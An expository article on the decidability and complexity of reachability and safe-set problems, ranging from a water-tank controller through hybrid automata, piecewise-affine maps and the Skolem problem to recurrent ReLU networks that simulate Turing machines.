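# Computational hardness and undecidability of reachability and safe-set problems

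## Reachability, safe sets and kinds of computational hardness

Reachability is the question of whether a system that changes over time can get from one set of states to another. Control engineers ask it about aircraft and chemical plants, and computer scientists ask it about programs. Most safety guarantees are claims that a system never reaches an unsafe state, for example that two aircraft never come within a kilometre of each other or that a program never overwrites the wrong memory. For some classes of systems, no algorithm can decide every such claim correctly, and for others, every known algorithm is impractically slow on the worst cases. Stating these limits exactly requires some control theory to describe the systems and some complexity theory to describe the limits, and a water tank can illustrate both.

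### Systems that change over time

A discrete-time system has a state x, which contains all the information about the system that affects its future, and a rule f that determines the next state by x(k+1) = f(x(k)), where k counts the steps. From a starting state x(0), the rule produces a single run, x(0), f(x(0)), f(f(x(0))) and so on. If a person or a controller can act on the system, the rule also takes an input u from a fixed set of allowed inputs, so x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)). In continuous time, a differential equation y′ = f(y) replaces the rule. It gives the speed and direction of change at every state, and a run is a solution that starts from a given y(0).

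*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) gives a single definition that covers both kinds of system and classifies them by whether time and space are discrete or continuous. It classifies neural networks as discrete in time and continuous in space, and the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as discrete in both. A computer is therefore also a dynamical system, and the hardness proofs depend on this.

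Now the tank. It holds 100 litres, and water enters through a pipe with a motorised valve. Nobody draws any water, which is the worst case for overflow. The state has two parts, the level h in litres and the inflow q in litres per minute, and q can be 0, 2, 4 or 6. The valve is slow. In one minute it can raise the flow by 2, lower it by 2 or leave it alone:

h(k+1) = h(k) + q(k)

q(k+1) = q(k) + u(k), with u(k) equal to −2, 0 or +2 and q staying between 0 and 6.

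A continuous version of the tank has h′ = q and q′ = u, where u can take any value between −2 and 2. If a float switch flips the valve between "opening" and "closing" while the water follows these equations, the tank becomes a hybrid automaton, a system with finitely many modes and a continuous motion in each.

### Two questions about overflow

The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter, here all states with h above 100. The reachability problem is to decide whether a given system has a run that begins in a given set of starting states and enters a given target set. If the target is the unsafe set, the tank never overflows exactly when no such run exists.

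The claim makes sense only once the valve's behaviour is fixed. Suppose the controller opens the valve as far as it will go while the level is below 85 litres, and closes it as fast as it can from 85 upwards. If the tank starts empty with the valve closed, after 16 minutes the level is 84 litres and the flow is 6 litres per minute. The level is still below 85, so the valve stays open, and a minute later the tank holds 90 litres with the flow still at 6. The valve now begins to close, but the level rises to 96, 100 and 102 litres, and the tank overflows in minute 20. With a threshold of 80, the level instead goes from 84 to 90, 94 and 96 litres, where the flow stops and the state never changes again.

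That simulation shows that the 80-litre rule prevents overflow from one starting state. To show this for many states at once, engineers look for an invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. Let K contain the states whose level is at most 100 when the flow is 0, at most 98 when it is 2, at most 94 when it is 4 and at most 88 when it is 6. If a state in K has a level of 80 or more, the valve closes by one notch, and the limits match that motion exactly: 88 litres with flow 6 leads to 94 with flow 4, then 98 with flow 2, then 100 with flow 0. If the level is below 80, the next level is below 86, which is under every limit. Either way the next state is in K, so K is invariant. Since K contains no overflowing state, checking this single step proves that no run from K ever overflows. The argument fails under the 85-litre rule, because 84 litres with flow 6 is in K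 but the next state, 90 litres with flow 6, is not.

"The valve can always prevent overflow" is a different claim because it concerns the hardware, regardless of the rule the controller follows. A set of states is control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed input keeps the next state in the set. Any union of control invariant sets is also control invariant, because the controller can use an input that works for whichever set contains the current state. There is therefore a largest control invariant set that avoids the unsafe set, called the maximal safe set or viability kernel. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the set of states from which some controller avoids failure for all time. The paper also explains why a controller cannot monitor only the unsafe set, since some states have not failed yet but can no longer avoid failure.

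For the tank the maximal safe set is K. Even if the valve closes as fast as it can, a flow of 6 still lets in 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 litres, a flow of 4 lets in 6, and a flow of 2 lets in 2. Any state above the limits of K therefore overflows whatever the controller does. The state with 90 litres and flow 6 has ten litres of room left and is already lost. (In the continuous version the water still to come is q²/4, so the limit at flow 6 is 91 litres instead of 88.)

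The two questions can have different answers for the same tank, because a reachability question is about whether a given controller works, while a safe-set question is about whether any adequate controller exists. An empty tank with a closed valve lies in K, so some controller can prevent overflow for ever, but the 85-litre rule still lets the tank overflow.

### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

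One tank is one question. A decision problem is an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of the same form, and each question in the family is an instance. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, writes decision problems as an input and a question, a layout that suits the tank:

Input: a capacity, a valve rule and a starting state.

Question: does the tank ever overflow?

A problem is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer on every instance. The same algorithm must work for all instances, because either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" trivially solves any single instance.

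If levels are whole litres, the tank problem is decidable. A tank of capacity C has 4(C + 1) states that do not overflow, so a run that has not spilled after that many steps has repeated a state and will cycle forever. For a 100-litre tank, 404 steps are enough to decide. Bollig's example of a decidable problem, whether a given Büchi automaton accepts any word, relies on similar reasoning. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads endless words and accepts those on which it passes through a final state infinitely often. It accepts at least one word exactly when it can reach some final state from its start and then return to that state. A search of the finite state graph checks this in time linear in the number of states and transitions.

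The counting argument doesn't work with infinitely many states, but reachability is often still semi-decidable, meaning that some algorithm confirms every yes instance but may run for ever on a no instance. This holds for any discrete-time system with one starting state, a rule that a computer can evaluate exactly, and a target set whose members the computer can recognise. The algorithm simulates the system and stops if the run enters the target. If the target is reachable, the simulation eventually shows it. If not, the simulation runs for ever without confirming that the target is unreachable.

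The classic problem of this sort is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable, since one can just run the program. It is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gets every instance right, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose there were a program H that always stops and correctly outputs whether any given program stops on any given input. Then one could write a program D that takes a program p, uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input, and does the reverse, looping forever if H outputs yes and stopping if H outputs no. When D runs on its own text, it stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H exists.

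A problem is decidable if both it and its complement are semi-decidable. Suppose one procedure confirms every yes instance and another confirms every no instance. We can then alternate between them, one step at a time. Every instance is a yes or a no, so one of the procedures must eventually stop, and the answer depends on which one does. Since halting is semi-decidable but undecidable, its complement, "this program runs for ever", cannot be semi-decidable.

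The same asymmetry applies to safety. If reachability is semi-decidable but undecidable for a class of systems, simulation eventually detects every unsafe system in the class, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe one. A safety certificate is a finite proof of safety that a terminating program can check. No single certificate format can cover all the safe systems in such a class, because a computer could then confirm the safety of any safe system by listing all possible certificates and checking them one by one.

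### Carrying hardness from one problem to another

Researchers usually prove a new problem undecidable by reduction rather than by repeating Turing's argument. A reduction is a computable translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. If halting can be translated into reachability for some class of systems, then an algorithm for reachability in that class would also decide halting, so no such algorithm exists. For a reduction to show that a new problem is hard, it must translate a known hard problem into the new one, not the reverse.

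The simplest case is the class of discrete-time systems whose state is a whole number and whose rule f can be any computable function. Any program can be encoded as such a system by numbering its configurations, where a configuration is the contents of memory together with the current place in the code. The rule f sends each configuration to the next, and the unsafe set contains the configurations in which the program has halted. The system enters the unsafe set exactly when the program halts. Reachability for this class is therefore undecidable, and safety is not semi-decidable.

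Undecidability is easy to prove when a system's rule can be any computable function, because those functions include every computer program. The more interesting results concern rules that seem too simple to compute with, such as those for clocks and tanks that fill at constant rates. The hard part of proving them is building a computer out of such parts.

### How much time, how much memory

Decidable problems differ enormously in how much computation they need. Complexity theory measures this against the length of the written input, so the convention for writing numbers matters. Bollig encodes rational numbers as a numerator and a denominator in binary. A tank capacity with thirty decimal digits fits on one line, but at 6 litres per minute a step-by-step simulation would need more than 10²⁸ steps to fill the tank. Simulation therefore takes exponential time in the length of the input, although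 for this tank a single division gives the filling time.

Each class in the table contains the problems that can be solved with certain resources. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of the input's length, and n is a number no larger than that length.

| Class | What a problem in it needs | An example with water |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm that runs in polynomial time | Does one tank under a simple fixed rule overflow within n minutes? |
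| NP | For every yes instance, a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Can some sequence of n valve settings make a network of tanks overflow? |
| coNP | For every no instance, a short disproof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Do all sequences of n valve settings keep the network from overflowing? |
| PSPACE | An algorithm that runs in polynomial memory, for however long it takes | Does a network with whole-litre levels and a simple fixed rule ever overflow? |
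| NEXP | For every yes instance, a proof of at most exponential length, checkable in exponential time | Can two operators, each seeing one gauge, agree beforehand on rulebooks that prevent overflow for n minutes whatever the rainfall? |

In the NP example, the short proof is the fatal sequence of settings. The coNP example reverses this, as safety problems over a bounded horizon usually do. One bad sequence refutes the claim that the system is safe, while a proof of safety may have to cover every sequence. In the PSPACE example, the program stores only the current levels and a step counter, though the run it follows may be exponentially long. The operators' rulebooks need an entry for each of the exponentially many histories of gauge readings.

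P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE because a program can try all short proofs one after another in the same memory. PSPACE lies inside NEXP because a machine with polynomial memory can pass through only exponentially many configurations before it repeats one.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it by a polynomial-time translation, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Other classes have similar terms, such as coNP-complete. Lance Fortnow's 2026 post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A proposed list of 300 names is quick to check, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups. This problem, map colouring with three colours, the travelling salesman and tens of thousands of others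 all reduce to one another, so a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for the rest.

### What rests on a conjecture

Undecidability is proved unconditionally, so no faster computer, cleverer algorithm or future discovery in mathematics will produce the program H. It also holds unconditionally that an NEXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, because NEXP is known to contain problems outside NP, and therefore outside P.

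NP-hardness and coNP-hardness rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP. PSPACE-hardness is at least as strong evidence against such an algorithm, because a polynomial-time algorithm for a PSPACE-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. The common inference from coNP-completeness that some safe instances have no short proof of safety requires the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP.

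As of early December 2026, P versus NP is open. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that, after 55 years, most computer scientists still expect the two classes to differ. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The result concerns the permanent, the polynomial obtained by dropping the minus signs from the determinant of a matrix. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that, by Anthropic's proof, circuits that compute the permanent of an n × n matrix using only additions and multiplications must have size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which grows faster than every polynomial. The theorem applies only to polynomials and circuits of that kind, so it does not resolve P versus NP.

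The other change affects how one should describe NP-hard problems. Many papers used to assume the exponential time hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and is false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this". According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. OpenAI released a refutation in the same week. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which Fortnow sets out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial times 2 to the power O(n log log n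 / √(log n)), where O hides a constant factor.

So it is no longer right to say that NP-complete problems as such are believed to need exponential time. They are still believed to need more than polynomial time, but lower bounds derived from the stronger hypothesis can no longer rely on it. The problems have not become easier to solve in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to show that its algorithm is no different from exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the two to differ.

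Experts disagree much more about how soon a proof of P ≠ NP might come than about whether the statement is true. Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof, by human or machine. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. A day later, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof now felt "not far".

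A proof settling whether P equals NP would change less for people who verify machines than one might expect. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the instances people care about. Standard solvers, which use a search method called conflict-driven clause learning, already solve many large instances of satisfiability, an NP-complete problem. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithm will ever beat them.

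## Undecidable reachability in hybrid automata

Researchers know fairly precisely which features make reachability undecidable for hybrid automata, such as the tank with a float switch. Very simple features are enough, since an automaton with five clocks and a stopwatch can simulate any computer program.

### Modes, flows, guards and resets

Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, build a hybrid automaton from a finite graph and n real-valued variables. The vertices of the graph are the modes. Each mode has

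- an initial region, which contains the values the variables may have if a run starts in this mode
- an invariant, the region that the variables must not leave while the automaton is in the mode
- a flow, which gives the speeds at which the variables may change.

Each edge leads from one mode to another and has

- a guard, the region where the variables must be for the automaton to jump along the edge
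- a reset, which lists the variables that receive new values during the jump and the range those values come from. All other variables keep their values.

A run alternates between letting time pass in a mode and jumping along an edge. The automaton may jump whenever a guard holds, and it must jump before the invariant fails. If it can't, the run gets stuck. The target in a reachability problem is a mode together with a region for the variables.

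In a rectangular automaton, each of these regions is a product of intervals with rational endpoints, so each condition concerns one variable at a time. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water level that falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second in one mode and rises at 1 to 3 in another, where the speed may vary within its interval. A condition such as "tank A is fuller than tank B" is not rectangular, because it links two variables. The equation h′ = q from the continuous version of the 100-litre tank is not rectangular either, because it sets the speed of one variable equal to the value of another.

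A clock is a variable that always rises at speed 1. A timed automaton is a rectangular automaton whose variables are all clocks and whose resets each assign a fixed value. A stopwatch is a variable that rises at speed 1 in some modes and stands still in others.

A rectangular automaton is initialised if every jump that changes a variable's flow also resets that variable. Clocks satisfy this condition because their flow never changes. A stopwatch satisfies it only if the automaton resets it at every stop and start, so it cannot add up separate stretches of time. Physical quantities usually violate the condition. For example, the water level in a tank keeps its value when the tank switches from filling to draining.

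### Where the boundary lies

Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved in 1994 that reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete. Henzinger and colleagues extended this result to all initialised rectangular automata in work first presented in 1995, so replacing exact speeds with intervals leaves the problem in the same complexity class. When they relaxed the conditions on these automata one at a time, reachability became undecidable in each case.

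| What the automaton may now do | Variables that suffice for undecidability |
|---|---|
| Change a variable's speed without resetting it | Clocks and one variable that switches between two different speeds |
| Copy the value of one variable into another | Clocks and one variable with a constant speed other than 1 |
| Compare the values of two variables | Clocks and one variable with a constant speed other than 1 |
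| Require one variable to rise at least as fast as another | Clocks and three other variables |

These results hold even if the automaton has a single starting state with every variable at 0, resets variables only to 0 and keeps them all within bounded intervals. The first row covers a timed automaton with one stopwatch, a case that had remained open after a 1992 proof that needed three. Timed automata stay decidable when guards may compare two clocks, but such comparisons cause undecidability once one of the variables runs at a different speed.

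### A computer made of clocks

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem for two-counter machines. A two-counter machine is a program with two counters that hold whole numbers of any size and start at 0. It can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from a nonzero counter, and branch on whether a counter is 0. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide which of them halt.

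The reduction turns a two-counter machine into an automaton with a group of modes for each instruction and one more mode for halting. Two clocks, c and d, store the counters. In the stopwatch version of the proof, a counter value of n corresponds to a clock value of 2^(1−n), so the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Every possible clock value fits between 0 and 2, so bounding the variables doesn't make the problem decidable. The construction depends on distinguishing very close values, which raises the separate question of what happens when small errors make them indistinguishable.

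A running clock's value keeps changing, so the automaton reads its clocks only at certain times. A reference clock a runs from 0 to 4 and restarts, so each round takes 4 units of time. The other clocks also restart from 0 when they reach 4. If a clock c is 1/2 at the start of a round, it reaches 4 after 3.5 units, restarts, and is back at 1/2 when the round ends. The stored number is the time between c's restart and the end of the round. To copy c into another clock, the automaton restarts that clock when c restarts, so both end the round with the same value.

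Two guarded edges test whether the counter is zero. At the start of a round, c equals 2 if the counter is 0 and is at most 1 otherwise. The edge with guard c = 2 therefore leads to the program's zero branch, and the edge with guard 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 leads to the nonzero branch.

To subtract 1 from the counter, the automaton must double c. It does this in three rounds with the stopwatch z. Here the counter goes from 2 to 1, so c must go from 1/2 to 1:

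| Round | What happens | c at the end | z at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 3.5 units c reaches 4, and c and z both restart from 0. | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | z stands still at 1/2. After 3.5 units c reaches 4 and restarts, and z begins to run again. | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | z runs throughout. After 3 units it reaches 4, and c and z both restart from 0. | 1 | 1 |

Only the second round needs a stopwatch, because z must hold the value 1/2 for 3.5 units of time and then increase by another 1/2. An initialised automaton would reset z each time it stopped or started.

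To add 1 to the counter, the automaton halves c by guessing the result and checking the guess. Suppose the counter goes from 1 to 2, so c must go from 1 to 1/2. The automaton restarts a spare clock b at an arbitrary moment. If that moment is 3.5 units into the round, b ends the round at 1/2. Three more rounds of the doubling procedure set another spare clock, b′, to 2b = 1. In the next round, the automaton allows c and b′ to restart only at the same instant. Both reach 4 after 3 units, so the run continues, and the automaton copies b into c in a final round.

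If b had been 0.4, b′ would have been 0.8. When c reached 4, b′ would have been 3.8, so neither could have restarted and the run would have got stuck. Stuck runs don't affect the result, because the reachability problem is only whether some run reaches the target.

A variable with speeds 2 and 1 can replace this guessing, so undecidability does not depend on it. To halve c = 1, z restarts together with c and runs at speed 1, ending the round at 1. In the next round, z runs at speed 2 and restarts on reaching 8, which happens after 3.5 units. c restarts at the same moment and ends the round at 1/2. Reversing the order of the two speeds doubles c.

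Meanwhile, d passes through its own rounds and keeps its value. The automaton can therefore carry out the machine's instructions one after another, and it has a run into the halting mode exactly when the machine halts. This completes the reduction, which uses only a, b, b′, c, d and z.

### Why resets make reachability decidable

The algorithm for initialised rectangular automata translates an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 clocks. The first step replaces each variable with two that track its lowest and highest possible values. Suppose a water level starts at 10 centimetres and rises at 1 to 3 centimetres per second. After 4 seconds, the lower tracker is at 14 and the upper one at 22. If the automaton now makes a jump whose guard requires at least 16 centimetres, the level must have been at least 16, so the lower tracker moves up to 16.

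This takes 2n variables, plus an extra clock to handle intervals that have no upper limit or exclude their endpoints. For example, if a variable can rise at any speed above 1, its highest possible value becomes infinite as soon as any time passes, and the extra clock detects that time has passed.

Each tracker now has one exact speed in each mode. Dividing a tracker that rises at speed 3 by 3 turns it into an ordinary clock, but this works only because of the resets. If the tracker switched from speed 3 to speed 1 while keeping its value, its clock would have to jump from one third of that value to the whole value. That would mean multiplying by 3, and multiplication by a constant is the operation needed to simulate the counter machine. If the tracker resets when its speed changes, its new value is a fixed constant, so no multiplication takes place. A tracker that stands still has one of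 finitely many constant values, and the mode can record which.

This leaves a timed automaton, for which Alur and Dill had already reduced the infinitely many clock settings to finitely many classes. If the automaton compares its clocks only with whole numbers up to K, two settings allow the same future jumps when each clock has the same whole part in both, the fractional parts are in the same order, and the same clocks are at exact whole numbers. The number of classes is exponential in n, but a search needs to store only one class at a time. This takes memory proportional to log V + n(log n + log K), where V is the number of modes, so the problem is in PSPACE.

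The decidable class is useful in practice because it can model clocks that drift in separate devices, with each clock's speed kept within an interval around 1. Henzinger and colleagues report that HyTech, a verification program for hybrid automata, checked a communication protocol with such clocks used in Philips audio components. HyTech also accepts linear hybrid automata, a wider class in which linear inequalities may link several variables. Reachability is only semi-decidable for this class, so HyTech may run forever on a safe system.

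### Constant speeds without clocks or resets

Reachability can be undecidable even when a hybrid automaton cannot reset its variables or choose when to jump. In *On the Analysis of Dynamical Systems having Piecewise-Constant Derivatives*, Asarin, Maler and Pnueli studied systems with neither feature. These systems divide space into finitely many regions with flat sides. In each region the state moves in one fixed direction at one fixed speed, and it changes direction only when it crosses into another region. The paper gives an algorithm for reachability in two dimensions and proves the problem undecidable in three or more.

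In the plane, a path cannot cross itself or another path, since the direction at each point is fixed. A path that keeps turning must therefore repeat itself or spiral inwards or outwards, and an algorithm can compute where the spiral leads. In three dimensions, paths can pass over one another, and such systems can simulate any Turing machine.

The algorithm for the plane still works if each region allows several directions, according to the survey *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015). But Asarin and Schneider showed in *Widening the boundary between decidable and undecidable hybrid systems* that reachability is undecidable for some two-dimensional hybrid systems, and that for others it is as hard as an open question about piecewise-affine maps.

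### Piecewise-affine maps

A piecewise-affine map divides space into finitely many pieces and applies an affine rule, x ↦ Ax + b, on each. ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, compute such maps. Applying the map repeatedly gives a discrete-time system. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon proved in 1994 that reachability is undecidable for piecewise-affine maps in two dimensions, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (Ghahremani, Kelmendi and Ouaknine, 2023). Two coordinates suffice because the digits of each can store half of a Turing machine's tape. Moving along the tape shifts the digits, which is an affine operation, and the leading digits determine which piece the state is in.

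In one dimension, nobody knew as of 2023 whether the problem is decidable, even for maps with only two pieces. The problem amounts to predicting whether a loop with one variable and one if-statement ever stops. Ghahremani and colleagues give this example of a two-piece map:

f(x) = 2x/3 + 2/3 if x is below 1/2, and f(x) = 4x/3 − 2/3 if x is from 1/2 up to 1.

From 0 the run goes to 2/3, 2/9, 22/27, 34/81 and 230/243. These values have no obvious pattern, but the denominator after k steps is exactly 3^k, because neither rule cancels a factor of 3. The run can therefore never reach 1/2, and it could reach 5/27 only at step 3, when it is at 22/27 instead. For this map and starting point, checking at most one step is enough to decide whether the run reaches a given target.

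Kurganskyy and Potapov (2015), in *Reachability problems for PAMs*, used this kind of reasoning to build an algorithm for all one-dimensional maps in which no prime divides the numerator of one slope and the denominator of another. The argument fails if the slopes are 2/3 and 3/2, because one rule can cancel a factor that the other introduces. Ghahremani and colleagues used different methods to solve reachability for all two-piece maps that never send two points to the same place.

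Extra structure can also make reachability decidable in higher dimensions. In *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, Varonka and Watanabe (2025) studied the maps that value iteration, a standard planning method, applies repeatedly to estimate the value of each state in a decision problem. For these maps, reachability is decidable in two dimensions, and in any dimension if the target is not a fixed point of the map.

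### Linear systems and the Skolem problem

The simplest systems have a single linear rule, x(k+1) = Mx(k), where M is a matrix of rational numbers. Ravindran Kannan and Richard Lipton proved in the 1980s that an algorithm can decide, in any dimension, whether such a system ever moves from one given point to another. No such algorithm is known for the Skolem problem, in which the target is a hyperplane, such as the set of all states whose first coordinate is 0.

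The usual statement of the problem is about sequences. A linear recurrence sequence is one in which each term is a fixed combination of the k terms before it, where k is the order of the sequence. The Skolem problem is to decide whether a given sequence of this kind contains a zero. *On the Subspace Orbit Problem and the Simultaneous Skolem Problem* (2026) explains why this is equivalent to reaching a hyperplane. As an example of order 3, take

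v(n+3) = 2v(n+2) − 3v(n+1) + 2v(n), with starting values 1, 2, 2.

The sequence continues 0, −2, 0, 6, 8, −2, −16, −10, 24, 46, 0, −90, with zeros at n = 3, 5 and 13. Computing more terms can never rule out another zero, but a theorem Trygve Nagell proved in 1948 implies that there are no others.

By the Skolem–Mahler–Lech theorem, the zeros of every such sequence form a finite set together with finitely many evenly spaced progressions. An algorithm can find the progressions, but the finite set remains an obstacle because no known proof of the theorem bounds its last member. With such a bound, one could compute the terms up to it and check which are zero.

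As of early December 2026, the Skolem problem is open. *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (November 2026) describes its decidability as "still open" after almost 90 years of research. Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, supplied the last missing case for sequences of order at most 4, but the general problem is unsolved from order 5 on. Nobody has proved it undecidable either, and the known lower bound, NP-hardness, is far weaker (*Higher Kloosterman sums in finite semi-simple algebras*, 2026).

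There is some reason to expect that an algorithm exists. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell (2026), in *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem*, propose a bound on the last zero. Let H be the largest of the order, the coefficients and the starting values, ignoring signs. After splitting off the evenly spaced zeros, they expect every remaining zero to satisfy

n < exp(exp(10 H log H))

once H is large enough. Their argument relies on a strengthened form of Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gap after a prime p to a constant times (log p)². They show that a later zero would create a stretch of numbers with too few primes of a certain common type. If the conjecture holds, the Skolem problem is decidable, but the resulting algorithm would be useless in practice. For H = 12, the bound already has more than 10^129 digits.

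Safety claims usually concern a half-space, such as all levels above 100 litres, rather than a hyperplane. The corresponding question for sequences, the positivity problem, is whether all terms are positive. If u(n) is an integer linear recurrence sequence, so is u(n)², and all terms of u(n)² are positive exactly when no term of u(n) is zero. An algorithm for positivity would therefore solve the Skolem problem.

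Similar difficulties arise in continuous time. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Dantam and Pouly, 2021) considers linear systems with inputs, x′ = Ax + Bu. One example is a car with a booster at each end that must come to rest at a given spot. If the boosters could push with unlimited force, we could use linear algebra to decide in polynomial time whether the car can reach every state. Real boosters have a maximum force, and for linear systems with bounded inputs in general, it is unknown whether reachability of a given point is decidable.

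Dantam and Pouly found algorithms for several special cases. Some work only if Schanuel's conjecture, a widely believed statement in number theory, is true. For hyperplane targets, they proved that the problem is at least as hard as a continuous version of the positivity problem, even with a single fixed input. They knew of no undecidability proof for linear systems with bounded inputs.

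## Undecidable reachability in repeatedly applied neural networks

Nobody knows an algorithm that decides, for every linear system x(k+1) = Mx(k), whether the first coordinate ever becomes 0, because this is the Skolem problem. Clamping every coordinate between 0 and 1 after each step makes the corresponding question undecidable. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, showed this for systems of the form

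x(k+1) = σ(Ax(k) + c), with σ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)) acting on each coordinate,

where A and c contain rational numbers. Such a system is a recurrent neural network. Each coordinate is a neuron that adds up a weighted combination of the previous values of all neurons and then applies σ. With a hard threshold in place of σ, every neuron would be either 0 or 1, and the problem would be decidable because N neurons would have at most 2^N joint states. Undecidability arises because a clamped neuron can take infinitely many values, so a single neuron can store a string of any length.

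### Storing a tape in one number

A Turing machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along an endless tape. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes there, which state comes next and which way the head moves. The tape to the left of the head and the tape from the head onwards each behave like a stack, a list that gives access only to its top item. When the head moves right, the machine removes the top symbol from the right stack and puts the newly written symbol on top of the left one.

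Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of bits as a number between 0 and 1 in base 4. The top bit gives the first digit after the point. A bit 0 becomes the digit 1, a bit 1 becomes the digit 3, and the digits 0 and 2 never occur. The word 101 has the digits 3, 1 and 3, so its number is

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

If x is the stored number, the stack operations need only affine formulas and σ:

- To read the top bit, compute σ(4x − 2). For 55/64, 4x − 2 is 23/16, which σ cuts down to 1.
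- To remove the top bit, compute 4x − 3 if it is 1 and 4x − 1 if it is 0. Here 4x − 3 = 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16 and encodes 01.
- To push a bit b, compute (x + 2b + 1)/4. Pushing 1 onto 7/16 gives 55/64 again.

In base 2, the reading step would fail. The word 1 would become 1/2, and a 0 followed by nine 1s would become 1/2 − 1/1024. The two words have different first bits, but their numbers differ by less than 0.001, and longer runs of 1s would bring them closer still. A function that outputs the first bit would have to jump at 1/2, and these networks compute only continuous functions. In the base-4 encoding, words that begin with 0 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and words that begin with 1 lie between 3/4 and 1. The reading function can rise from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4, so a slope of 4 is enough.

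A year earlier, *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) had avoided the problem by simulating a machine with three counters and storing a count of s as 1 − 2^(−s), much as the clocks in the hybrid automaton proof store 2^(1−n). This simulation is slow because a tape with n symbols becomes a number exponentially large in n, and counters change by only 1 at a time. The base-4 encoding removes that slowdown.

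### Choosing an operation without multiplying

The network must also choose between reading, pushing and removing. Its neurons cannot multiply their inputs together, so it cannot choose by multiplying each possible result by 1 or 0 and adding them up. Jordan Pollack had built a universal network that used multiplication in 1987 and conjectured that multiplication was necessary.

Siegelmann and Sontag replaced them with clamps. For two bits a and b, σ(a + b − 1) is 1 only if both are 1, so it equals their product. A similar trick switches an operation on or off. Let t be the top bit, and let c be 1 if the network should remove it and 0 if the stack should stay as it is. The new value of the stack is

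σ(σ(4x − 2t + 3c − 4) + σ(x − c)).

For the word 101, x is 55/64 and t is 1. If c = 1, the first inner term is 4x − 3 = 7/16 and the second is 0, so the top bit disappears. If c = 0, the first term is 0 and the second is 55/64, so the word stays the same.

The network takes four steps for each step of the machine, plus some time to read the input. It needs 1,058 neurons to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine's program. This number stays the same however much tape the machine uses, because the neurons that hold the tape store a longer tape as values with more digits. It is also undecidable whether such a network ever comes to rest.

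### A network four neurons wide

Most modern networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), instead of σ. Since σ(z) = max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1), a ReLU network can carry out the same operations. It usually has several layers, and iterating it means feeding the last layer's output back in as the next input.

In *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026), Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved that very narrow ReLU networks can simulate any Turing machine exactly when applied repeatedly. For each machine, they construct in polynomial time a network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four neurons in any layer. The number of layers grows polynomially with the size of the machine's program but does not depend on the tape length or running time. The number of iterations is proportional to the running time. Applying the construction to a universal machine gives one fixed network that can run every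 program.

The four coordinates of the state have separate jobs:

- x₁ holds the tape to the left of the head.
- x₂ holds the machine's internal state, followed by the rest of the tape.
- x₃ is scratch space.
- x₄ is a flag that shows whether the state is a valid encoding.

Suppose the machine has four internal states, numbered 0 to 3. If it is in state 2 and the tape from the head onwards is 101, then x₂ has the base-4 digits 2, 3, 1 and 3, so x₂ = 183/256. A separate coordinate for the internal state would have required a fifth neuron.

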